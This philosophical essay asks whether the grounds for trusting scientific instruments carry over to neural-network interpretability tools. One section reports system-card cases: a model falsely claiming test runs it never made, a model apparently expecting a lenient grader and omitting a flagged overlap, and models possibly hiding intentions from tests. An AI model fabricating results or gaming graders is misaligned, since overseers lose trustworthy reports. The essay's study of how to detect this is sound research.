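# When scientific instruments can be trusted, and whether the same grounds hold for tools that read neural networks

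## What it takes to trust an instrument, and the tools that read neural networks

The epistemology of experiment, a branch of the philosophy of science, studies the reasons scientists have for believing their experimental results. Its standard example is the microscope. A biologist looking at a blood cell through a microscope sees a small dark spot and wants to know whether it is in the cell or was produced by the lens. She cannot check with her naked eye, because she sees no spot without the microscope. An instrument here is any apparatus or procedure that turns something people cannot inspect directly into a reading they can inspect, so anyone who relies on one faces the same problem. An artifact is a feature of the reading that comes from the instrument, the preparation of the specimen or the analysis rather than from the object under study. A warrant is a reason that justifies believing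 the reading.

Researchers who study artificial neural networks now face the biologist's problem. They can print out every number a network computes, but the numbers are unlabeled, so researchers have built tools that turn the numbers into statements such as "this text is in French" or "the network treats this conversation as a test." Companies have begun to cite such statements when they judge whether a model is safe to release. Microscopists and physicists spent a long time finding out what makes a reading trustworthy, and it is an open question how many of their reasons hold for the new tools.

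### Microscopes before and after Abbe

For much of the microscope's early history, it was sensible to distrust it. In 1800 Xavier Bichat, often regarded as the founder of histology (the study of tissues), would not allow a microscope in his laboratory. He wrote, "When people observe in conditions of obscurity each sees in his own way". The philosopher Ian Hacking tells the story in *Microscopes*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening* (1983), and sides with Bichat.

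The lenses of the time had about eight chief aberrations, and two of them are enough to explain the ban. Lens makers polished glass by random rubbing, which produces a spherical surface. This surface focuses light rays at a single point only when their angle i to the axis is so small that sin i nearly equals i. Rays at wider angles focus elsewhere, so a point in the specimen looks like a smear. Glass also bends light of different colours by different amounts, so a sharp red image lies on top of a blue smear, or the other way round. Opticians knew by 1758 how to reduce the colour error by joining lenses made of two kinds of glass, but microscopes improved slowly. As late as the 1860s, microscopists were still having serious debates about whether the globules they saw were elements of living matter.

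The globules were artifacts. Hacking does not explain why belief in them lasted so long. A likely reason is that a lens that smears points produces round blobs whether or not the tissue contains any, so every observer using a similar lens sees them.

Specimen preparation caused trouble as well as bad optics. Living matter is mostly transparent, and microscopists owed much of their progress after 1860 to the new aniline dyes, which made microbes visible. Most of those dyes are strong poisons, so a stained cell is usually dead and quite possibly damaged, with structures that the preparation created and that even a perfect lens would show in fine detail.

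Physics seems to offer a remedy, since someone who knows how light travels through the instrument should be able to work out which parts of the image come from the specimen. Before 1873, microscope users mistakenly thought they had this knowledge. They took the microscope to be a strong magnifying glass, in which the specimen absorbs some light and lets the rest through, and the lenses bend the rays by ordinary refraction into an enlarged pattern of light and dark. Ernst Abbe, a physicist who worked for the optical firm of Carl Zeiss in Jena, showed in 1873 that this account was wrong.

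Abbe wanted to resolve the fine parallel lines on the shell of a diatom, a microscopic alga. Lines so close together act as a diffraction grating. Part of the light goes straight through, and part leaves at fixed angles. The first of these diffracted rays makes an angle θ with the straight beam, where

sin θ = λ / d,

λ being the wavelength of the light and d the distance between the lines. The straight beam alone says nothing about the spacing. The lens has to catch at least the first diffracted ray as well, and the image forms where the two interfere. In mathematical terms it is a Fourier synthesis, a pattern rebuilt from whichever waves the lens managed to collect.

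Magnification alone cannot make a microscope show fine detail. Suppose green light with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres shines from straight behind on lines 0.5 micrometres apart. The wavelength divided by the spacing, λ/d, is 1.1. No angle has a sine of 1.1, so in air there is no diffracted ray, and the viewer sees an evenly lit field without lines at any magnification. Oil with a refractive index of 1.5 between the specimen and the lens shortens the wavelength to about 0.37 micrometres. The diffracted ray then leaves at about 47 degrees, and a lens wide enough to catch it will show the lines.

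People had therefore misunderstood the instrument for two centuries. A president of the Royal Microscopical Society went so far as to conclude that ordinary and microscopic vision cannot be compared. Others continued to resist Abbe's theory. In 1901 the standard American textbook, Gage's *The Microscope*, noted that many favoured the older view. Its 1916 edition acknowledged that striking experiments supported Abbe but added that ordinary use never meets the conditions of those experiments, and the passage stayed much the same until 1941. Meanwhile, craftsmen kept improving English microscopes, mostly through experience, and by 1910 the best of these resolved detail at least as well as Zeiss's.

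The new physics did not change what microscopists believed about their specimens, and much of what they had seen before 1873 was right. Hacking adds a later case, which he learned of from the philosopher Heinz Post. The field emission microscope produced pictures of ring-shaped molecules, which scientists took as confirmation of the carbon rings that Kekulé had postulated for benzene in 1865. At first they thought the pictures were in effect shadows, produced by absorption. They later decided that diffraction produced the pictures, but they still accepted them.

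A sceptic can reply that beliefs sometimes survive out of habit, and that the globules had persistent believers too. Hacking considers the suspicion that the whole business is a confidence trick and rejects it, because microscopists have other ways of telling artifacts from real structure. His examples do support the limited conclusion that when people held a correct belief before and after the theory changed, the discarded theory cannot have been what justified it. He holds that people need theory to build a microscope but not to use one. For example, an interference-contrast microscope surrounds objects with lopsided fringes. Optical theory explains them, but a technician who knows no optics soon learns to disregard them. Nor can a biologist learn from even the best theory of light whether her dye deformed the cell.

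Hacking says physics plays a part in the microscopist's conviction, but a relatively small one. He also borrows a definition of a good image from a textbook by E. M. Slayter, which doesn't require the image to resemble ordinary seeing. On this definition, an image is a map of the interactions between the specimen and the radiation. The map is good if, once the viewer has set aside the aberrations and artifacts, it preserves the relationships between parts that are actually present in the specimen. An instrument can therefore use light, electrons or sound, and it doesn't need a lens.

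### Three accounts of why readings deserve belief

Philosophers were late to ask what other grounds there are. The logical positivists thought that observations justify theories, and Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend answered that theory already shapes every observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), both camps considered only the finished observation, not the work of producing it. That changed with the New Experimentalism, a movement whose leading figure was Hacking.

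Hacking mainly relied on two grounds for trusting an instrument. The first is that instruments that work by unrelated physical processes give the same picture. The second is that the experimenter can interfere with the object, say by injecting fluid into a cell, and watch the expected change occur. Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of experiment, accepted both but looked for more, because some objects can be studied with only one kind of apparatus and can't be interfered with. He added calibration, which means testing an instrument on a case whose answer is already known, though critics consider this circular and call the problem the experimenters' regress. He also counted it in an instrument's favour if it rests on a well-supported theory, as the electron microscope does. Peter Galison, a historian of physics, studied how large experiments end. In his histories,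 most of the work goes into ruling out backgrounds, which are events that imitate the effect but have another cause, and physicists from different instrument traditions find different kinds of evidence convincing.

Even together, the grounds on these lists do not guarantee that a result is true. Physicists have applied them carefully and still published results that turned out to be false.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

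The neural network behind a chatbot is a long series of arithmetic steps in layers. The input text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns lists of numbers into other lists, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the list, or vector, of numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given input. Training sets the arithmetic, so no engineer decided what a particular number should stand for, and researchers can read the numbers exactly without knowing what they mean.

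A neuron, which is a single entry of the vector, is hard to interpret by looking for what makes it large. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey of the field, that single neurons respond to several kinds of thing at once. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features in a vector than the vector has entries, which it can do as long as each feature is active only rarely. A feature is a property or variable that the network itself is supposed to represent, though the field has no satisfactory formal definition of the term.

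A probe starts from a property that the researcher already has in mind. She collects texts, labels each one (French or not French), records the activation x for each text, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from x. The linear version is

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training chooses the weights w and the offset b. The sigmoid maps the result to a number p between 0 and 1, which can serve as the probability that the text has the property. If the probe works, the property varies along the direction w in activation space.

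A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second, small network that researchers train to rebuild the activations of the first from a few entries of a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(Wx + b), reconstruction = Df.

ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. The vector f usually has many more entries than x, and each column of D is a direction in activation space. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following loss small over a great many activations:

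loss = ‖x − Df‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … ).

The squared error pushes the reconstruction to be faithful, and the penalty, whose strength λ the researcher sets, pushes most entries of f to zero. A latent is one entry of the dictionary, its direction together with its activation. After training, people or language models read the texts on which a latent is most active and write a label for it. A latent does not necessarily match a feature of the network.

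As a toy example, suppose that activations have only two entries and that a French sentence produces x = (3, 0.4). A probe for French with weights w = (2, 1) and bias b = −4 computes 2 × 3 + 1 × 0.4 − 4 = 2.4. Since sigmoid(2.4) is about 0.92, the probe's reading is a probability of about 92 per cent that the sentence is French.

Suppose an SAE has three latents, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). Let the rows of W be those same directions, and let every entry of b be −0.5. Then Wx + b = (2.5, −0.1, −2.62), and ReLU leaves f = (2.5, 0, 0). The reconstruction is (2.5, 0), the squared error is 0.5² + 0.4² = 0.41, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.25, for a loss of 0.66. The reading is that latent 1 is active and the others are inactive, but somebody still has to find out what latent 1 responds to. The reconstruction also loses the 0.4 in the second entry of x, so the SAE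 has missed something real if later layers of the network use it.

Such losses are large in practice. In a result that Sharkey and colleagues cite, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. To find one, they choose a task and a set of inputs, draw the network as a graph whose nodes are components (sometimes SAE latents), and search for the nodes and edges that matter to the output. The usual test is activation patching. Researchers run the network on "the capital of France is" and on "the capital of Italy is", copy one component's activation from the Italian run into the French one, and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards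 Rome. If it does, the component carries something that differs between the two prompts. The test cannot detect information that the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

After cutting down the graph, researchers form hypotheses about what each remaining part does and test them with experiments. They then score the circuit on faithfulness (how closely it approximates the behaviour of the whole network), minimality (whether it includes unnecessary parts), and completeness (whether it leaves out parts that matter).

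### What an artifact would be for each tool

Whether a probe can be trusted depends on what the researcher claims it shows. Suppose she trains one to detect French, but the French texts in her training set are shorter than the rest. The probe may have learned to detect short texts instead, in which case its output for a long French letter would be unreliable. She can catch this artifact of the training data by testing the probe on long French texts and short texts in other languages.

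More subtly, a probe can be accurate everywhere even though the network makes no use of the information. Sharkey and colleagues stress that researchers can train successful probes on activations with no causal connection to the output. In that case, the reading "this activation contains information about language" is correct, but the reading "the network uses this direction to decide what language to answer in", taken from the same p, is an artifact. The weaker claim is enough for some purposes, such as when a company only wants an alarm that goes off at the right times.

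An SAE artifact is a latent that is produced by training the SAE and corresponds to no feature of the network. The loss function can produce one even when the data and code contain no errors. Suppose a network handles two features separately, along the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but in the training texts they nearly always occur together and with equal strength, giving x = (3, 3). With b set to zero for simplicity, a dictionary with one latent per feature rebuilds x exactly, with f = (3, 3) and a penalty of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. A dictionary with a single latent along the diagonal also rebuilds x exactly, with one activation of about 4.24 and a penalty of about 0.42. (Both dictionaries use directions of length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by stretching D.) Training favors the diagonal latent because its penalty is lower, although the network has no such unit.

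The latents an SAE learns also depend on its training texts. Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text in chat format had them. Labeling can also introduce errors. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to interpret directions in the activations of BERT, an older language model, and the meanings they found changed dramatically with the dataset that supplied the example texts. The directions stayed the same, so at least some of those meanings came from the examples.

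In circuit analysis, patching replaces some of a network's activations with others. This can give later layers a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use, and a component can then look important because of the researcher's own interference. According to Sharkey and colleagues, Miller and colleagues showed that faithfulness scores depend on how the experimenter carries out the intervention, and that a circuit may approximate the network's average performance on a task while doing poorly on individual examples. A diagram of such a circuit would describe the average over the dataset and might not describe what the network computes on any single example.

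### Readings of this kind as evidence of safety

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, releases each new model with a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks. It has used all three families of tools in preparing these cards. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from 2025, has a section on probing the model's internal representations of being evaluated. In early 2026, Anthropic experimented with using SAE features and attribution graphs, a form of circuit analysis, to help assess the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6.

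The newer cards also use a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates the activation at each token into a short description in English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, explains that the company wants such a tool because a sufficiently clever model could hide its intentions from behavioural tests. A Claude model acting as an automated investigator searched transcripts that monitoring had already flagged for places where the descriptions differed from the model's visible reasoning or went beyond it. People then reviewed the findings. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, which was not quite the version that went on sale. Anthropic concluded that none of the findings pointed to a significant misalignment problem, and it included that conclusion in its case about the model.

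In one transcript, the model wrote two versions of a computer opponent for a browser game and told the user that in its runs the second version "wins decisively". At those tokens the tool produced phrases such as "never actually ran it in the session". There were indeed no runs, because the model had no way to run code. Anthropic also concludes that the model was aware of the fabrication as it wrote, but the card's only evidence for this is the tool's descriptions. An activation late in a conversation can carry a lot of information about what came before, including the absence of any test, and a tool that writes fluent English could turn that information into a remark about invention even if the model was unaware of fabricating anything.

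An example in Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 is harder to check. The model was auditing expenses and found that overlapping rules would count one receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both charges and note the overlap. At the same tokens, the tool produced "maybe the grader is lenient" and "the grader likely won't care", although no grader appears in the prompt or the model's text. The final answer gave the double-counted total and left out the note. The model may have omitted the note because it expected a lenient grader, or it may simply have lost track of it. Only the tool's descriptions favour the first explanation, and their value as evidence depends on whether the idea of a grader came from the network's activations or from the tool that translated them.

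## Agreement between unrelated instruments

Only one tool produced the idea of a lenient grader, so there was nothing to check its reading against. The obvious remedy is to look again with a different tool. Hacking considered agreement between different instruments the most natural and most important reason to believe what a microscope shows, and he illustrated it with an example from his first experience in a laboratory.

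### The dense bodies

Platelets are small blood cells that clump together to stop bleeding. A low-power electron microscope, which sends a beam of electrons through the specimen, shows dark dots inside them. Biologists call the dots dense bodies because they block electrons. The dots moved and changed as cells developed or fell ill, and biologists guessed that they played some part in how blood works. But the electron microscope itself might have been producing the dots, and Richard Skaer, Hacking's mentor in the laboratory, expected to prove that it was.

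Hacking describes the test in *Microscopes*. The researcher lays thin slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid that has a capital letter in each square. She photographs the slices with an electron microscope and picks out striking arrangements of dots. Then she treats the same slices with a fluorescent stain, which absorbs light of one colour and gives off light of another, and photographs them again with a fluorescence microscope. She can use the letter, say P, to confirm that both pictures show the same bit of the same cell. When Skaer compared the pictures, he found the dots in exactly the same arrangement in both, and after five minutes with the finished micrographs he was convinced that he had been wrong.

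Electrons passing through matter and a dye giving off light have almost nothing in common physically. If the electron microscope had created the dots, we would not expect the fluorescence microscope to show dots in the same places. Hacking's argument from coincidence is that it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two such different processes kept producing identical patterns that were artifacts. He adds that nobody in a laboratory spells this out, because one look at the pairs of pictures is enough to convince people.

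The argument is strong largely because the two pictures agree on a detailed arrangement of dots. Suppose each picture shows five dots, each in one of 100 distinguishable positions. There are about 75 million ways to place five dots, so a microscope that scattered false dots at random would have about one chance in 75 million of matching the other picture. If the two microscopes agreed only that there were some dots, that would be much weaker evidence. The early microscopists' agreement about globules was of this weaker kind.

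However, both of Skaer's pictures showed the same slice. If the slicing had left five specks of debris, both microscopes might have shown them. The comparison therefore showed that the electron microscope had not produced the specks, but something done to the specimen beforehand still could have.

Later work has explained why the two instruments agreed. The medical review *Platelet δ-Storage Pool Disease* (Dupuis, Bordet and colleagues, 2020) describes the dense bodies as storage granules about 150 nanometres wide, with three to eight in each platelet. It credits Skaer and his co-workers with the first paired fluorescence and electron pictures of them, published in 1981 and made with the dye mepacrine. Calcium in the granules stops the electrons, whereas mepacrine binds to the energy-carrying molecules ADP and ATP, also stored there, so the two microscopes were detecting different contents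 of the same granules. People whose platelets lack the granules tend to bleed, so the biologists' early guess was right.

Skaer didn't need this knowledge to reach his conclusion, and he couldn't have got it from his pictures. Hacking stresses that a microscopist can be sure the dots are in the cell without any idea what they are. He recalls an electron micrograph that *Life* magazine printed on its cover in 1947 as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later said the label made no sense at the time, because nobody yet understood enough about what a gene was.

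Scientific realists hold that successful theories are true and that the invisible things they postulate exist. They often argue that a false theory could make so many correct predictions only by a cosmic accident. Hacking's argument is similar, but he does not offer it as a general defence of realism, and no theory is at stake in it. "Dense body" is just a name for whatever shows up dense in the electron microscope, and the only question is whether it belongs to the specimen or to the apparatus. Hacking also does not think that agreement is conclusive. A driver who sees dark patches at the same place on a hot road from several angles will conclude that they are puddles and not a mirage, and she may still be wrong. Agreement is one reason microscopists believe what they see, alongside biochemistry and experiments such as injecting fluid into a cell.

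### A shrunken grid, and van Fraassen's reply

Hacking did have one opponent in the realism debate in mind, Bas van Fraassen. Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism says that accepting a scientific theory commits a person only to believing what it says about observable things. He counts a thing as observable if people could perceive it without instruments. Jupiter's moons are observable because an astronaut could travel there and see them, but a blood platelet is too small for anyone to see without a microscope.

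Hacking replied that people can shrink the visible world instead. The manufacturer of the lettered grids draws a large grid in pen and ink, reduces it photographically and deposits metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but a dozen kinds of microscope, working by unrelated physical processes, all show the squares and letters of the original drawing. Anyone who doubts that the disc has this shape must suppose that the manufacturing process went wrong and that twelve kinds of microscope all happen to show the intended grid anyway, which Hacking thinks only a believer in a deceiving demon could do.

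The case is persuasive about grids but applies only partly to dense bodies. Dupuis and colleagues prepare their platelets on grids with 200 squares to the inch, so each square is about 0.13 millimetres across, more than 800 times the width of a dense body. A microscope that renders sharp metal edges correctly at that scale could still produce false dots in soft tissue at a much smaller scale. Hacking's claim that the manufacturing process is reliable is also slightly circular, because he says people know this by checking the grids with microscopes.

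Van Fraassen (2001) argues in *Constructive Empiricism Now* that a microscope is less like a window than like an engine that creates new things to look at. He compares its images to rainbows, which he calls "public hallucinations". Everyone can see a rainbow and a camera can record it, yet there is no coloured arch in the sky. Some images of this kind are pictures of real things, such as the reflection of a tree in a pond. An observer can look at both the tree and its reflection and measure how they are related. She can only postulate that a microscope's image of a single-celled animal is related to an object in the same way. Van Fraassen does not deny that the animal exists, but he says that science does not require anyone to believe it does.

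One objection to van Fraassen is that he puts too much weight on human eyes. *Experience generalized*, a chapter by the philosopher John Norton, traces the authority of experience to the unbroken physical connection between the object and the record. Instruments can provide that connection without sense organs. Van Fraassen can respond that people know about the connection only through theories of the instrument.

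His objection to the argument from coincidence, published in *Images of Science* (1985), is more practical. Instrument makers compare images while they are developing their microscopes. They look for similarities that persist from one image to the next, discard the ones that don't, and adjust their machines to bring out the rest, so it is unsurprising that the finished instruments agree. In *Scientific Representation* (2008), he attributes the agreement to "our latching onto significant regularities in the phenomena" (quoted in Edward Feser, 2026) rather than to any contact with unobserved things.

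Tuning can produce agreement between instruments. If a laboratory rejected every stain until it found one that lit up where the electron microscope showed dots, the match would prove very little. But tuning explains agreement only on the specimens used for it. Two thermometers adjusted to match in ice water and boiling water can still give different readings in a bowl of soup. According to Hacking, Skaer expected the arrangements of dots he was comparing not to match, so he had no motive to tune one microscope to the other.

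Van Fraassen can accept this and say that the regularity in the images extends to new specimens. His position is consistent but leaves the agreement unexplained, which he accepts because he does not think science has to explain things by appeal to what cannot be observed. *Ground Truth and Virtual Reality* sets out to strengthen his side of the debate, but it calls his reply to Hacking formally correct but unsatisfying. A biologist can remain neutral. Even on van Fraassen's view, she has to separate patterns that persist when she changes the instrument from patterns that vanish, and she does this by comparing unrelated instruments.

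### What agreement is worth in numbers

Bayesian reasoning measures the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the readings if the pattern is real divided by the probability of getting them if it is not. Multiplying the earlier odds that the pattern is real by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose an instrument shows a pattern with probability 0.9 if the pattern is real and 0.1 if it is not. One positive reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which raises the probability that the pattern is real from 50 to 90 per cent. If two such instruments are independent and both show the pattern, the ratio is 0.9² / 0.1² = 81, and the probability rises from 50 to nearly 99 per cent.

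Here, two instruments are independent if someone who already knows whether the pattern is real can't predict one instrument's result any better by learning the other's. Their mistakes must be unrelated, but two good instruments will still usually agree because they detect the same things.

Now suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the instruments share one source of error, such as a chemical that deforms every specimen, and that in this case they always agree. Any number of them is then worth no more than one. If n instruments all show the pattern, the two probabilities are

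P(all show it, if real) = 0.7 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.9

P(all show it, if not real) = 0.7 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.1.

For two instruments these come to 0.837 and 0.037, and the ratio drops from 81 to about 23. Further instruments hardly help:

| Instruments that all show the pattern | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 0.3 chance of shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 81 | about 23 |
| 3 | 729 | about 25 |
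| 4 | 6,561 | about 24 |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | about 17 |

Two independent instruments would both show a false pattern one time in 100. The possibility of a shared error alone produces false agreement three times in 100 (0.3 × 0.1), and adding more instruments of the same sort never reduces that figure. The ratio falls after the third instrument because four independent instruments would all detect a real pattern only about 66 per cent of the time, so unanimous detection starts to suggest a common cause. As more instruments are added, the ratio falls back towards 9, the value of a single reading.

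Disagreement can therefore strengthen the evidence. If three instruments show the pattern and a fourth does not, they cannot all share an error that forces them to agree. The ratio is then 81, more than three times what it would have been had all four agreed. This holds only because the example assumes that either all the instruments share the error or none do. In practice, the three that agree might share an error that the fourth does not. Reducing the chance of a shared error also helps. If a researcher can lower it from 0.3 to 0.05, two agreeing instruments give a ratio of about 56, which is higher than any number of agreeing instruments could give at 0.3.

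### The mesosome

Bacteriologists were once misled by an error shared across techniques. When they began to examine certain bacteria with electron microscopes, they saw a bag-shaped membrane structure, which they called the mesosome. *Defending Robustness* (Culp 1994) recounts that microscopists prepared their specimens by a variety of techniques and for 15 years took the resulting pictures as evidence that mesosomes existed. They eventually concluded that the preparation had produced them. The main cause was chemical fixation, the use of chemicals to preserve the structure of cells. According to *Two Artists Combine Art, Science, and Skepticism*, a magazine piece about an artist who once worked in microbiology, researchers realised in the late 1970s that mesosomes did not appear in unfixed cells.

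Philosophers often call agreement between different methods robustness, a term William Wimsatt used in an influential 1981 essay. Wimsatt also warned of pseudo-robustness, in which methods look independent but share an assumption or a flaw. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness failed as a test of what is real in the case of the mesosome. Microscopists had varied their techniques and still believed in an artifact, and in his view they did not use robustness to decide between conflicting observations. Sylvia Culp replied that he had read too little of the research literature. In *Defending Robustness*, she argues that the more robust body of data eventually counted against the mesosome, and that microscopists justifiably relied on those data when they rejected it. In a 1995 article, she added that techniques can check one another when their users interpret the results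 with different theoretical assumptions.

Both accounts can be partly right, because they emphasize different stages of the episode. During the 15 years, a microscopist who only counted the techniques that showed mesosomes would have wrongly concluded that they were real, because many of the differences between the techniques were in steps that did not matter. Researchers later varied the step that mattered, fixation, by comparing fixed with unfixed cells. Rasmussen's challenge still has some force, because it is easier to tell which differences mattered once the dispute is over.

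### Hudson's case against robustness

Robert Hudson, a philosopher of science, thinks that agreement played no important part in the mesosome case. *Mesosomes* (Hudson 1999) criticises Culp's history and claims that microbiologists worked out which way of preparing cells was reliable and believed what it showed, which Hudson calls reliable process reasoning. His book *Seeing Things* (2014) extends the claim to the search for dark matter and to Jean Perrin's measurements of the number of molecules in a given amount of substance, a standard example of robustness.

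Hudson also argues that robustness is poor reasoning in principle. Its defenders need the methods to be independent, but he finds that nobody has made clear what independence means. He also says that a scientist with one best method gains nothing from adding worse ones and can safely ignore them.

Jacob Stegenga, who reviewed *Seeing Things* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, rejects both points. The philosopher Elliott Sober had defined independence much as the calculation above does. Two witnesses are independent if, given that a claim is true, one witness's report does not change the probability of the other's. Hudson objected that by this reasoning a witness's report would be independent of itself, so hearing it twice would double the evidence. Stegenga answers that this is a mistake in probability, because given that a witness has made a report, the probability that she made it is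 1, whereas before anyone heard her it was usually lower.

Stegenga argues against ignoring weaker methods by imagining one small randomised trial in which a drug reduces the risk of death by 2 per cent, and ten large studies of a less trusted kind in which it raises the risk by 1 per cent. No sensible doctor would look only at the trial. A weaker instrument can add useful evidence if it is independent of a stronger one. Suppose it shows a real pattern with probability 0.7 and a false one with probability 0.3, which gives a ratio of about 2.3. If the stronger instrument has a ratio of 9, the two ratios multiply to 21.

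Hudson's advice makes more sense when the weaker methods share a flaw, as the methods that showed mesosomes did. A scientist who knows that fixation deforms membranes should ignore images of fixed cells, however many agree. But she may well have learned about the flaw by comparing methods, so reliable process reasoning does not obviously replace robustness. Stegenga concludes that robustness is useful but fallible. He grants Hudson that this fallibility is awkward for philosophers who base scientific realism on robustness, but Hacking had not used his own argument that way.

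### When varied evidence supports a claim less

In 2003, Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann built a Bayesian model in which more varied evidence sometimes supports a hypothesis less than repetitive evidence does. Their model assumes that an unreliable instrument gives random answers. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to this assumption because a bad lens, for example, makes the same mistake each time. When he modelled unreliable instruments as biased, always answering yes or always answering no, fully independent instruments gave more support than instruments that shared all their faults. Making partly independent instruments more independent could still reduce the support, but only if each instrument was at least 82 per cent likely to be unreliable.

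Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, separated two kinds of variety. Evidence can come from sources with different faults, or it can concern different consequences of the hypothesis. They found that variety of consequences can weaken support for the hypothesis even when the sources are good. In a medical version of one of their examples, a doctor thinks it 50 per cent likely that a patient has a disease. Each of two chemical markers appears in a third of people with the disease and in 1 per cent of healthy people. The laboratory is 75 per cent likely to be reliable. If it is not, there is about a one in three chance that it reports every marker as present, and otherwise it reports every marker as absent.

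The probability of disease rises to 79 per cent when the laboratory reports the first marker, then falls to 67 per cent when it reports the second as well. Only about one sick patient in nine has both markers, so the doctor has to take seriously the possibility that the laboratory always reports a positive result. If the laboratory had tested the first marker again instead, the probability would have stayed at 79 per cent, because in this model a laboratory that repeats a test always gets the same result.

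In another example, the two reports come from independent sources, each with an even chance of being reliable. Two positive reports on the same consequence raise the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 85 per cent, while two on different consequences raise it only to 79. Skaer's comparison was of the stronger kind, because it used two instruments with unrelated faults to examine the same dots.

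Claveau and Grenier also varied each kind of independence by degrees. When the sources checked the same consequence, a small increase in the independence of their faults reduced support only if each source had less than about an 18 per cent chance of being reliable. Making the consequences slightly more varied reduced support in more than a quarter of the combinations of numbers they tried. They point out that this fraction cannot be used to estimate how often the problem arises in real research, because nobody knows how common each combination is. They conclude that scientists can still prefer varied evidence as a rule of thumb.

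### Conditions for agreement to count

Agreement between instruments counts as evidence only if they had a real chance of disagreeing. They must examine the same part of the specimen, as the lettered squares ensured, and give readings detailed enough to reveal a mismatch. Each instrument must also be more likely to show the pattern when it is real than when it is not. A stain that produces dots in every specimen has a likelihood ratio of 1, so its agreement adds no evidence.

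For agreement between instruments to count as evidence, their possible mistakes must have different causes at every stage, from preparing the specimen to analysing the final picture. A researcher can list the steps her methods share and change those first. When fixation was a shared step, researchers learned more from one unfixed bacterium than they would have from another hundred fixed ones. To list the shared steps, a researcher has to know something about how the instruments work, which qualifies Hacking's low opinion of theory. He needs some physics to call electron transmission and fluorescence "essentially unrelated chunks of physics". That physics can be quite crude, since someone who has never heard of Abbe's diffraction theory can still know that one microscope uses electrons and the other uses light and a dye.

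Finally, the researcher must not have adjusted the instruments until they agreed on the pattern, and she must count the ones that fail to show it. If an independent instrument shows real patterns with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.1, its failure to show a pattern has a likelihood ratio of 1/9, which cancels one success. Hacking mentions that dense bodies do not show up under every technique. A biologist may set such a failure aside if she has a separate reason to expect it, such as knowing that the stain binds to nothing in the granules. If her only reason is that the stain failed to show the dots, she is choosing instruments by their results, and their agreement is no longer evidence.

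## Whether interpretability tools agree, and whether their agreement counts

The tools that read neural networks have a good deal in common, so their mistakes may not be independent. The tools do look different from one another, as Skaer's two microscopes do. A probe, for example, needs labelled texts, while an SAE does not. A third tool, the mean-difference direction, is simpler than either. The researcher averages the activations for texts with a property and subtracts the average for texts without it.

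### What the tools share

All three read the same activations, often from a single layer, so they can all miss a property that the network handles at another layer. They can also all detect information that the network never uses. Their agreement would then seem to confirm a researcher's mistaken belief that the network relies on that information.

The tools also tend to use similar texts. Suppose the first entry of an activation rises by 2 when a text is French and the second rises by 3 when a text is short. If every French text in the training set is short and every non-French text is long, the average activation is (2, 3) for French texts and (0, 0) for the rest, so the mean-difference direction is (2, 3). A typical French text in the set scores 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13 along this direction and the other texts score 0, which puts the halfway cutoff at 6.5. A long French letter, (2, 0), scores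 only 4 and counts as not French, while a short English note, (0, 3), scores 9 and counts as French.

If the texts scatter around their averages in a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction, a trained probe would find the same direction and cutoff, and so make the same two mistakes. An SAE could also merge the two features into a single latent along (2, 3), because doing so lowers its penalty. That latent would be more active on the English note than on the French letter. All three tools would then agree, but on a mixture of language and length.

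The tools also rely on the assumption that a concept is a direction, but some research suggests that networks have features that no single direction captures. If a network arranged the months in a circle, a mean-difference direction for summer against winter would run straight across it, and an SAE might cut it into arcs with one latent for each. Both results would look sensible without revealing the circle.

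Finally, a language model often writes the labels, and its descriptions can be too broad. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts resembling those that activate a latent, then checked whether the new texts activated it too. Of 1,347 latents that had scored well for interpretability, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer. Poor imitation does not explain these failures, since people judged 79 per cent of a sample of the texts that failed to activate their latents to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of genuine examples. Two latents labelled "harmful requests" could therefore respond to different requests.

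Researchers can change the labeller to check whether a result depends on it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a new way of training SAEs made their latents easier to describe. One language model wrote the descriptions and another scored them, then they swapped roles. In five of eight networks, the scores of the most important latents rose whichever model wrote the descriptions. This makes it less likely that one labeller's quirks produced the improvement, but swapping roles can't reveal a bias that both labellers share.

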